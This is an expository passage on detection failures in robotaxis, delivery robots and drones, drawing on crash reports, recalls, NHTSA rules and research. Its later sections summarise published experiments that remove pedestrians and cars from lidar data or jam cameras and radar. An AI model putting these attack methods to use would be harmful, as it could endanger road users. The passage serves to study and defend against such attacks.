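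Reports from bystanders are a poor guide to what a car detected. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car moved off from a stop sign. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that her father rushed forward with her pushchair to shield her, and that the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believed he had saved her life, but Waymo said that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had stopped before he stepped in. The father also said that the car had displayed a signal that it was yielding, so both accounts suggest that it detected someone. At the braking rate used above, a car travelling at almost 17 miles an hour can stop within 4 metres, but a parent watching it move towards a fallen toddler can't know that it will.

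### Cruise's internal documents

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other US cities. On November 6, 2023, Sam Biddle described some of its internal safety documents in The Intercept article *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*. Cruise's staff had written that the cars might not take extra care around children, and that the cars would need to tell children from adults to do so. The company lacked a precise classifier for small road users, and its cars had encountered so few children that the staff had little basis for estimating the risk. After simulating an encounter with a small child, the staff could not rule out that a car with no human driver would have hit the child.

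In one test drive, a Cruise car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a wing mirror at 28 miles an hour (45 kilometres an hour). Because the car had detected the dummy, this was a failure of response. Stopping from that speed takes about 11 metres. The mirror strike suggests that the planner steered the car past the dummy but left too little room. If so, a longer detection range might not have prevented the collision.

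Cruise denied that its cars had been failing to detect children or take appropriate care around them. A spokesperson said the software had detected children but failed to classify some of them as children. The company acknowledged that in simulations that summer its cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside. It said that it had fixed the problem and that it had not occurred on public streets. Cruise estimated that a collision with a child might happen once in 300 million miles, and said there had been none on the road.

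A car should brake for anyone it detects in its path, but classifying a pedestrian as a child matters earlier, while the child is still on the pavement. A child 2 metres from the car's path who suddenly runs at 3 metres a second will be in front of the car after 0.67 seconds. Even if the car brakes the instant the child moves, it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 10 miles an hour or less. It therefore has to slow down before the child moves, but if it did that for every adult on the pavement, it would drive through the city very slowly. If it can't tell which pedestrians are children, it will pass them at the speed set as safe for adults.

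The documents describe several kinds of failure. Treating a child as an adult is a misclassification, and passing too fast or too close is a wrong response. Losing track of a child at the roadside is the closest to a true miss, although Biddle's article doesn't establish whether the detector, a filter or the tracker was responsible.

Safety engineers are supposed to write down everything that could go wrong, so a warning in the documents that cars "may" take too little care is weaker evidence than a measured failure. The published extracts, which a journalist chose, contain no miss rate for children. But a company has no reason to invent faults in its own product for internal use. The staff's remark about having met too few children is especially credible, and it undermines the company's estimate of one collision in 300 million miles. Cruise had driven only about 5 million miles without a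 human driver. Even if its cars hit no children over that distance, this would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that they hit fewer than one child every 1.7 million miles. Supporting Cruise's figure by driving alone would take about 900 million miles without such a collision, so the estimate must have come mostly from simulation and assumptions.

By the time Biddle's article appeared, Cruise's cars were already off the road for another reason. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim 20 feet (6 metres) to the kerb. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled all its cars to update their software (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). General Motors closed the business in December 2024. According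 to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), California regulators also fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the dragging. This is a reason to be cautious about Cruise's assurances on children too.

NHTSA had begun investigating Cruise before the documents became public. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) shows that the question was again whether the cars took appropriate caution around pedestrians in the road. The incidents that prompted the investigation included one, caught on video, in which a Cruise car accelerated into a crossing while two women and two children were walking over it. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* quotes the agency's statement that the number of such incidents "is unknown", and explains that the public had no easy way to report unsafe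 driving by driverless cars.

### Fleet-wide crash figures

Waymo's strongest defence is its overall record. In December 2025, the company said its cars had injury crashes at a fifth of the rate of human drivers, and injury crashes with pedestrians at a twelfth of the rate, according to TechCrunch. By November 2026, it was reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. A fleet that often failed to detect people in the road could hardly achieve this.

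They don't reveal how well the cars detect children, because adults dominate the totals. Suppose human drivers would have injured 120 pedestrians over the same distance, 6 of them children. Two imaginary fleets could each cut the total to a twelfth:

| Pedestrians injured | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 114 | 5 | 10 |
| Children | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 10 | 10 |

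Fleet A is hardly safer for children than human drivers are, while Fleet B hits none. Publishing the age of each injured pedestrian would help distinguish the two fleets, but the numbers would still be very small. By January 2026, federal records showed two cases of a Waymo car making contact with a child, according to KQED. The earlier one appears to be that of a teenage passenger in Arizona who was getting out when the car stopped on his foot, which has little to do with detecting pedestrians. That leaves one relevant collision, in Santa Monica. For a fleet with one such collision, the expected number over the same amount of driving could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold difference, using the same 95 percent range as for the drone trials.

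Deaths are also too rare to easily measure the safety of driverless cars in general. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study of how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Collisions with children are a small share of all collisions, so a fleet would have to drive far more miles to demonstrate its safety around children.

Even with an exact count of collisions, calculating a rate would require a measure of how often the cars encounter children. Total mileage is a poor measure because a taxi that works mostly at night or on main roads passes few children. A better one would be the number of children a car passes, or at least the number of trips it makes through school zones at the start and end of the school day. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of school-zone trips, but that answer is among the blank ones. Comparing the fleet with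 human drivers would require the same figure for those drivers, since parents on the school run probably pass many more children per mile than a taxi does.

Measures of severity designed for crashes between cars do not help either. One graph on Waymo's safety page shows the share of crashes that changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. It sensibly leaves out crashes with pedestrians, because hitting a 30-kilogram child at 6 miles an hour would slow a two-tonne car by only about a tenth of a mile an hour. At 28 miles an hour, the impact could kill the child and would still slow the car by less than half a mile an hour.

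Counting collisions also doesn't measure how well driverless cars detect children. A car can hit a child it has detected, as Waymo says happened in Santa Monica, and missed detections that do no harm go unreported. The cars' own recordings would provide more direct evidence. They could show how long each child was in view before the car detected them, and whether that took longer than for an adult at the same distance. The comparison is worth making because detectors in image tests missed about twice as large a share of children as of adults, but Waymo has not published one.

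## Recalls and accident reports involving low, thin or small objects

Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024. Such collisions rarely hurt anyone, but they lead to recalls and investigations whose files document failures in everyday service. The files give weaker evidence about the causes of these failures, because they depend heavily on what the companies report.

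A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and fix it. In the three robotaxi recalls described here, the company had already installed the main software fix across its fleet when it filed the report. The number of vehicles in such a recall includes every vehicle that ran the faulty software, whether or not it failed.

| Case | Vehicles | Crashes | Fault described in the file | Fix | Kind of failure |
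|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, barriers (recall, 2025) | 1,212 | 16 | The way cars detected barriers or responded to them | New software | Not clear; several are possible |
| Waymo, utility pole (recall, 2024) | 672 | 1 | Low "damage score" for the pole, and no hard road edge on the map | New software and map | Wrong response |
| Tesla, remote parking (investigation, 2025–26) | about 2,585,000 | 97 | System or user failed to detect obstacles or respond; two cases of blocked cameras | Six software updates | Out of view in some cases, not clear in others |
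| Avride (investigation opened 2026) | about 200 | 16, of all kinds | Unsafe lane changes; failure to avoid vehicles and objects | Recall for sideways manoeuvres only | Not clear for stationary objects |

### Chains and gates

Waymo issued both of its recalls during a federal investigation that began in May 2024. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, in which cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, or appeared to break traffic rules. Ten days later, NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

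An object that a driver sees clearly can still reflect little light back to a lidar. With beams 0.4 degrees apart, as in the earlier example, a chain that sags by 30 centimetres crosses only about four beams at 10 metres. A solid gate reflects far more light, so thinness is a poor explanation for collisions with gates.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in, Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the car responded. This wording covers most of the six ways to miss an object. The detector may have misclassified a chain as harmless, a filter may have removed most of the chain's points, or the planner may have failed to respond to a correct detection. The report doesn't break down the 16 collisions by cause, and the box for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported".

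The report also makes it hard to tell how well the fix worked. Waymo released the new software on November 7, 2024, and finished installing it on December 26. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, and the report does not state whether that car already had the update. Waymo wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figures.

The dates show no clear trend before the fix either. NHTSA's letter cited seven collisions over almost 17 months, and Waymo later disclosed nine more over a partly overlapping period of about nine months. The fleet was growing, and by then both NHTSA and Waymo were looking for such collisions, so the higher monthly rate may not mean that the cars were getting worse.

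Waymo had identified the problem and was working on updates before NHTSA began asking about it. The recall notice came in May 2025, more than four months after the last car received the fix, so anyone who relied on recall notices would have learned of the fault only after Waymo considered it solved.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*). The number of known crashes had grown more than sixfold in 14 months, partly because some were new and partly because the opening count was a minimum, drawn from company reports and videos bystanders had posted online.

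### A pole that the car had detected

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole. It was travelling at 8 miles an hour (13 kilometres an hour), according to The Robot Report. With the brakes and half-second delay assumed in earlier examples, a car can stop from that speed in less than 3 metres, so the Waymo car did not need to detect the pole from far away.

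NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

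The report does not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, which a car needs to avoid braking for every plastic bag. The system must have detected the pole to score it, so it responded wrongly to the pole rather than missing it. The last condition implies that a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash.

Faults that need several conditions at once are hard to find by testing. If each of the four conditions were present at one pole in ten, independently of the others, all four would be present at one pole in 10,000. Waymo's cars could then pass thousands of poles safely before hitting one.

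Waymo changed both the software and the map. A hard road edge on the map keeps the car away from a pole even if the software gives the pole the wrong damage score, but only if the pole was there when Waymo made the map. The car depends on the new software to avoid any pole added later.

### Tesla's remote parking feature

Actually Smart Summon lets a Tesla owner call the car across a car park with a phone app. The owner has to watch the car and can stop it by releasing a button. In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025). It had one complaint and at least three media reports of crashes, and described all four cars as "failing to detect posts or parked vehicles". It had also received 12 complaints of similar crashes with an older version of the feature.

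When the investigation closed in April 2026, the count had risen to 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards as the objects most often hit.

The description of the cause had also changed. According to the closing document, "the system or person using the app" had failed to fully detect the surroundings or respond to them. The agency had far more cases by then, and the user is responsible for supervising the car. But the new wording makes it impossible to tell how many crashes began with a failure of the car's own detection. The opening document had plainly attributed its four cases to such a failure.

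Obstacles out of view probably caused some of these crashes. Most incidents happened early in a session, for example when the car reversed close to an obstacle or a kerb, and the app did not show the user everything around the car. Tracking software can store the position of a bollard that has dropped below the camera's picture, but a car that has just started up may have no earlier images of it. Tesla stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors to new cars from 2022, and the investigation covered cars both with and without them. The closing document doesn't separate the two groups, so their crash rates can't be compared to see whether the sensors helped with short bollards.

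In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. Summon did not recognise the blockage, kept driving and hit parked cars. The users' phones showed the blocked view, but neither user stopped the car. In January 2025, Tesla released four updates to improve detection of blocked cameras.

Tesla made the other two updates after a crash with a gate arm at a garage exit. In February 2025, it added a network that estimates which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, and in November it added detections from a separate network. These changes suggest that Tesla believed perception was at fault, although it may simply have had the improvements ready.

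NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. The agency said incidents occurred in "a fraction of 1%" of millions of sessions. If there were only 2 million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600. The true rate is likely higher, because an owner who scratches a bumper on a bollard may never tell Tesla or NHTSA.

### Avride and open car doors

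Avride runs robotaxis in Dallas with Uber. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes involving Avride's cars, all with a human operator in the driver's seat. The agency's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, or struck stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. It does not give the number of crashes of each type.

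In December 2025, an Avride car travelling at 14 miles an hour (23 kilometres an hour) hit the open driver's-side door of a parked pickup truck while passing it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Avride's report to the agency. Both of the truck's doors were open. In a later case, also on Platform Aeronaut, an Avride car's mirror struck the open rear door of a parked SUV.

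A detector can pass the usual overlap test and still leave out an open door. Suppose the truck's body is 2 metres wide and an open door sticks out 90 centimetres on each side. Seen from behind, a correct box would be 3.8 metres wide. A box of the same height around only the body would have an overlap score of 2.0 ÷ 3.8, or 0.53, which counts as a successful detection. A planner relying on this box would steer straight at the door. It is unclear from Avride's report whether this happened, or whether the car detected the door and left too little room.

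Avride issued a recall in August 2026, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only sideways manoeuvres towards vehicles in the next lane and doesn't mention stationary objects. The stated cause is that the system may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which describes the behaviour without explaining it. The main fixes restricted lane changes, and Avride had installed them by April 27, before the investigation opened. Avride has said that its incidents per mile have steadily declined, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026).

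The basic counts in this case vary between documents. The opening document cites 16 crashes but lists 18 reports, because three of them are versions of the report on the pickup truck. According to the recall report, the agency cited 21 incidents. The only reported injury is also in doubt. Avride first reported no injury in the pickup crash, then changed the entry to a minor injury in January 2026 after hearing from the other party's insurer. In May it changed the entry back, because it had received no evidence of an injury and the other side had stopped replying. The federal data therefore included an injury in March that was gone by June.

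### A security robot and a toddler

The best-known case involving a ground robot remains in dispute. On July 7, 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, came into contact with a 16-month-old boy. The robot stands 5 feet (1.5 metres) tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kilograms). It had nearly 30 sensors and a sensing range of more than 300 feet, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016).

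Knightscope (2016) stated in its incident report that the child ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. The company told KTVU that the robot's video showed it had stopped before the child looked back at his parents, ran into it and fell (*Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*). The boy's mother told ABC7 that the robot hit her son's head, knocked him face down and kept moving. She said it then ran over his right foot. A fuller version of her account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, adds that she pushed against the robot but failed to stop it, and that her husband had to pull the child away. The boy had a swollen foot and a scraped leg.

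If Knightscope's account is right, the robot detected the child and responded, so the case is not a miss. The mother's account implies that the robot failed at least once after the boy fell. Sensors often have a blind zone low down near a robot's base, so a robot could plausibly detect a toddler while he was running and lose him when he was lying against it. The boy's swollen foot fits the mother's account better than a simple fall, but it does not prove that a wheel caused the injury. Knightscope held the robot's video and motor records, which could probably settle the matter. The shopping centre took its robots out of service after the incident.

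Delivery robots meet many more people, but their public record consists mostly of individual complaints. In 2024, for example, an Arizona State University employee alleged that a Starship delivery robot had knocked them over on campus. The allegation does not establish which step failed. The robot may not have detected the person, or it may have detected them but expected them to move aside or turned too late.

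### A crane, a cable and a false landing

Delivery drones have hit thin structures, whose geometry should make them hard to detect. In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. The following month, an MK30 caught an internet cable while climbing after a delivery in Waco, Texas.

In both cases the drones failed to avoid real obstacles, but the collisions alone aren't enough to tell which step failed. A drone may detect a cable too late to turn, or plan its climb through a space it has wrongly classified as clear. The second drone to hit the crane had the same design as the first and approached in similar conditions, so whatever caused the first collision was likely to cause another.

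Two earlier MK30 crashes had a different cause, closer to a false alarm than a missed obstacle. In December 2024, both drones fell during tests in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB documents reported by Bloomberg, their lidars gave false altitude readings after a software update had made them more sensitive to rain. The drones' software registered a landing and cut power to the propellers about 60 metres above the ground.

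An earlier Amazon drone had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. Bloomberg's sources thought that such switches could have prevented the Pendleton crashes, but Amazon rejected that conclusion. The physical argument for a second, independent check is strong, because rain can cause a false lidar reading but does not press a switch. The crash sequence does not show whether Amazon's replacement for the switches should have provided equal protection.

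### Different reporting rules for cars, robots and drones

Most federal data on driverless car crashes come from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A company therefore need not report that its car detected a toddler late and stopped 10 centimetres away.

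For driverless cars, the order still covers many minor collisions. According to an agency statement on OMB.report, companies must report damage above $1,000. They must also report lesser damage if the car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object, so they must report a robotaxi that scratches its bumper on a chain.

The rule is much looser for driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Their makers have to report a crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. A crash in which a supervised car only breaks a bollard is exempt. The order also covers only publicly accessible roads. When the Summon investigation began, Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the order, but the agency eventually counted 97.

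The order applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it seems not to cover pavement robots. Avride also operates delivery robots in Austin, Dallas and Jersey City, according to The Next Web. If one of its cars hits a pedestrian in Dallas, the company must tell the agency within five days of learning of it, but the order apparently doesn't require a report if one of its delivery robots hits a pedestrian on the pavement.

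Operators of small commercial drones in the US must report an accident to the Federal Aviation Administration if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than 500 dollars of damage to property other than the drone. Under this rule, an operator doesn't have to report a drone that hits a branch and falls into an empty field, because only the drone is damaged. Because reporting rules differ for cars, robots and drones, the number of reports for each can't be meaningfully compared.

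### From crash counts to failure rates

Reports made under the order give an idea of how common collisions with objects are among reported crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 144 of them, the vehicle drove forward into something and no other moving vehicle was involved. Of these, 111 were collisions with stationary or other objects, about 8 percent of all the crashes, and 88 of the 111 vehicles had no safety driver. The categories don't separate a low kerb stone from a tall pole. They also group pedestrians with animals, so the 21 crashes in that group can't be used to count children.

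These figures are shares of reported crashes, not failure rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Even mileage would not be enough to calculate a failure rate for barriers, because a car on a motorway encounters no chains. If Waymo's cars encountered 10,000 closed gates and chains in the period of the 16 collisions, they hit one in 625, but if they encountered a million, they hit one in 62,500. The recall report fits both rates equally well.

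Companies with better recording equipment tend to report more crashes. A robotaxi operator receives data from its own cars almost immediately, while a carmaker may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the revised order did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

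Companies can also ask the agency to keep confidential the written description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Without the description, the public data may show only that a car hit a fixed object at a certain speed. In its 2024 letter to Waymo, the agency asked for much more, including video of the 30 seconds before each impact, matching displays of the car's planned path and an explanation of its decisions. Waymo could request confidentiality for those answers too. An outsider can therefore know that a car hit a chain but have no way to find out whether its sensors detected the chain.

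## Experiments on jammed and spoofed sensors

After a crash on the road, outsiders can rarely check what the sensors recorded. On a closed track, researchers know what was in front of the sensor and can compare its data with and without interference. The most detailed experiments concern lidar, and some of them made real objects disappear from the data, which has much the same result as an ordinary miss.

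### Removing a pedestrian from lidar data

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, made objects disappear from the data of a 16-beam spinning lidar. Such a lidar normally keeps only the strongest return from each pulse, and software deletes returns that seem to come from very close to the sensor because readings at that range are unreliable. The researchers created strong false returns that appeared to come from this range, so the lidar discarded the real returns and the software deleted the false ones. In one outdoor test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary car, 4 metres in front of it, and all the pedestrian's lidar points vanished while they crossed the affected area.

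To measure the effect on detectors, the team deleted points from recorded street scans of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles. They chose examples that a lidar detector had found with high confidence. The table gives detection rates for three systems that combine lidar with a camera, before and after the loss of a slice of lidar data 3 degrees wide:

| System | Pedestrians, full data | Pedestrians, slice removed | Vehicles, full data | Vehicles, slice removed |
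|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 17% | 72% | 56% |
| AVOD | 80% | 9% | 82% | 72% |
| Autoware | 63% | 12% | 44% | 23% |

Pedestrian detection suffers more than car detection because pedestrians are narrower. At 10 metres, a 3-degree slice is about half a metre wide, which covers most of an adult but less than a third of a car. A child 30 centimetres wide fits inside the slice at 6 metres or more.

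Nobody interfered with the camera in these tests, but it rarely kept the systems from missing the pedestrian. Autoware's fusion, for example, confirmed an obstacle only if the camera's and the lidar's detections overlapped by at least half, so it missed the obstacle if either detection was lost. According to Zhang and colleagues, removing lidar points leads to a collision when the fusion relies mainly on lidar and the object stays hidden at close range. The systems also missed 20 to 37 percent of the pedestrians with full data, so a miss alone is poor evidence of an attack.

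The lidar data contain better evidence of an attack. A removal attack leaves an empty wedge, a range of directions from which the lidar records no returns, not even from the road. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary street scans almost never contain a gap wider than 1 degree. When a detector overlooks a pedestrian, the pedestrian's points are still in the data.

CARLO, a defence program designed to reject false objects, made the problem worse because it sometimes wrongly classified the last few points of a real pedestrian as fake and deleted them. With CARLO running, the average slice needed to hide a pedestrian shrank from 3.3 degrees to 2.7. CARLO might also delete the points from a child who returns only a few, even without an attack.

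### Older and newer lidars

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2024, compares nine lidar models from different generations. Many of the newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random, and one gives its pulses a pattern, called a *fingerprint*, that the receiver checks. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers.

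| Lidar | Protection | False points added | Real points removed in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | 78% |
| VLP-32c (2017) | None | 9,711 | 72% |
| L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | 91% |
| Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | 80% |
| Helios (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | 25% |
| XT32 (2020) | Fingerprint | 113 | 2% |

(The removal figures are for a method that works on both generations. Helios's figure is low mainly because of its very tall field of view, and near the middle of that view it did about as badly as the others. Another new model, the OS1-32, lost only 28 points, but its laser has a different wavelength from the one in the experiment, so this says little about its defences.)

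Random timing protects a lidar better against convincing false objects than against the removal of real ones. The team could draw a chosen shape, such as a car or a person, only on the VLP-16, the oldest model. On lidars with random timing, the false points landed at scattered distances and looked like speckle. An attacker can remove a real object without placing points precisely, because scattering the object's points is enough to destroy its shape. In an outdoor test, five parked cars went undetected for more than ten seconds.

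The researchers also simulated a car driving at 40 kilometres an hour towards a stationary one. When removal began 20 metres away, the car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and Helios, and in none with the XT32. The detector sometimes lost the stationary car with the XT32 too, but apparently too briefly for the tracker to lose it.

Training data also made a large difference. The team tested several versions of PointPillars, a common lidar detector, on false cars whose points had been scattered by random timing. The version trained on nuScenes reported a car every time, while the version trained for the Apollo driving platform did so in only 10 percent of cases on average. In removal attacks, the nuScenes version was better than the Apollo version at detecting the real cars. It could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which, like a low confidence threshold, makes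 misses less likely but false alarms more likely.

Stronger fingerprints would make small objects harder to detect. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses for each measurement, but eye-safety limits cap the total energy, so each pulse must be weaker. By the paper's formula, range falls with the square root of the number of pulses, so using four pulses instead of one would halve it. Faint returns from small or dark objects would be among the first the sensor would miss.

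### The same pedestrian with and without interference

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented at the same conference in 2025, described a removal method that overcame the XT32's resistance by defeating fingerprinting within a limited part of the view. In that part, it removed 96 percent of the XT32's points and all of the points from the AT128, another fingerprinting lidar.

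They also tested removal on a moving car, which a person drove along a private road at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour, counting each successful attack as a miss, and how often it did so with no interference:

| Distance | Horizon, no interference | Horizon, interference | AT128, no interference | AT128, interference |
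|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the Horizon, interference clearly caused the misses. With the AT128, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres, with or without interference. The paper describes the 50 percent miss rate at that distance as an attack success rate, but the interference may have contributed nothing. Within 10 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in 68 percent of cases without interference and 27 percent with it.

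In the AT128's undisturbed tests, the detector found the pedestrian more reliably at 55 metres than at 15, the opposite of what we would expect from the geometry. Perhaps the Apollo detector did not suit this lidar's data. Whatever the reason, a record of only the detector's output could not distinguish an attack at 25 metres from an ordinary miss.

The team also tested the interference on a vehicle driven by Autoware. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but with it, the vehicle drove into the inflatable at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another run, at 15 kilometres an hour, a false wall made the vehicle stop until the interference ended.

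### Recovering objects from a jammed lidar

Unlike clean removal, jamming a lidar scatters the points at random. Hardly any point has a neighbour within 5 centimetres, so the points no longer form surfaces. Filters that delete isolated points remove some of the noise but can't restore the objects.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, found that the real reflections survive in the lidar's raw signal. For each measurement, a lidar records how the incoming light rises and falls over time, then picks out a peak and discards the rest. Many modern lidars take several measurements at once. Light from an outside source reaches all the receivers together and leaves the same pattern in each, whereas reflections from objects at different distances arrive at different times. The team trained a neural network to find the shared pattern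 and remove it.

The researchers tested the reconstruction method on a lidar built with a major supplier to give access to the full recordings. Jamming reduced three detectors' scores almost to zero. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92 percent of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73 percent in driving tests at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. Its average precision in the stationary tests was 69.4, slightly above the 67.1 it scored without jamming.

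These results cover only vehicles. In the paper's simulated tests, the network restored about 86 percent of points on nuScenes scans, counting a point as correct if it was within half a metre of its true position along the beam. That is accurate enough for a car, but two points on the front of a 15-centimetre box could both pass this test and still be almost a metre apart. They would then no longer form the upright surface that keeps an object from being removed with the ground.

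Attackers can disrupt lidar with electromagnetic interference as well as with lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this interference can disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even in products that have passed strict tests of electromagnetic compatibility.

### An object made of three points

Hiding a small object takes far less interference. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, a traffic cone 4 metres away returned about 70 points. That number should fall roughly with the square of the distance, to about three at 20 metres, because a more distant cone covers fewer beams vertically and fewer measurements horizontally.

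Suppose the software ignores any cluster of fewer than three points, and each point has a 10 percent chance of being lost. A car that returns 300 points keeps about 270, which barely affects detection. A cone that returns three points keeps all of them only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the software misses it in more than a quarter of the scans. If the software also requires detections in two consecutive scans, it detects the cone in both scans of a given pair only 53 percent of the time. Raindrops, dirt on the sensor or a weak attack could each cause this loss.

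Even the 2 percent loss measured on the XT32 would remove at least one of the three points in about 6 percent of scans, so a lidar that resists an attack well enough to protect a car can still occasionally lose a small object.

### How far the lidar results reach

Until 2025, physical experiments were done at short range and mostly with stationary targets. Cao and colleagues worked within 10 metres, and their car drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 kilometres an hour. The 2025 tests extended the range to 110 metres, but on a straight, flat private road, with equipment that had to stay aimed at one lidar on a known type of vehicle. A person was driving in the runs at 60 kilometres an hour, so those runs tested only detection.

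The main physical tests used adults, vehicles, a cone and an inflatable car, and none measured how often a child or a low object disappeared. The results also do not apply directly to robotaxis, because Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could not test Waymo's lidars, which are not on sale, and a robotaxi may have its own defences.

Simulation can cover more situations. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection for testing lidar detectors, contains more than 460,000 scans with simulated false objects or missing points, based on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. But simulated interference may differ from real interference. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), a study of how spoofing lidar affects a robot's estimate of its position, adding false points worked better in simulation, while removing real ones worked better on a real robot. The researchers could add false points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

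### Dazzled cameras

A camera records brightness on a limited scale, often from 0 to 255. Suppose a child's coat has a value of 40 and the road behind it 60. If a bright light scatters in the lens and adds 220 to both, they would reach 260 and 280, but the camera records both as 255. The coat then looks the same as the road in that part of the picture, and no software can recover the difference from that frame. This is called *saturation*, and it leaves a white patch, often with streaks or a pale veil around it.

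The camera may respond to a strong light by shortening its exposure. At a quarter of the exposure, the brightness values of the coat and road in an unaffected part of the picture drop to 10 and 15, a difference that noise can easily hide. The light can therefore hide a child who is well away from the white patch in the picture. The system often still detects large objects because part of their outline lies outside the affected area, but a distant child or a box may fit entirely inside it.

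A low sun, oncoming headlights and a deliberate beam can all cause these effects. Bright light can also create false objects. In the 2025 driving study, an infrared camera was supposed to locate a lidar by its light. At one point, the brightest spot in the image was sunlight reflected from a street lamp. At another, strong light inside the lens produced a ghost image that a neural network misidentified as the lidar.

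### Radar and ultrasound

Jamming a radar raises its *noise floor*, the background level that an echo must exceed to count as a detection. Because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, a noise floor 16 times higher halves the range at which the radar detects a given object.

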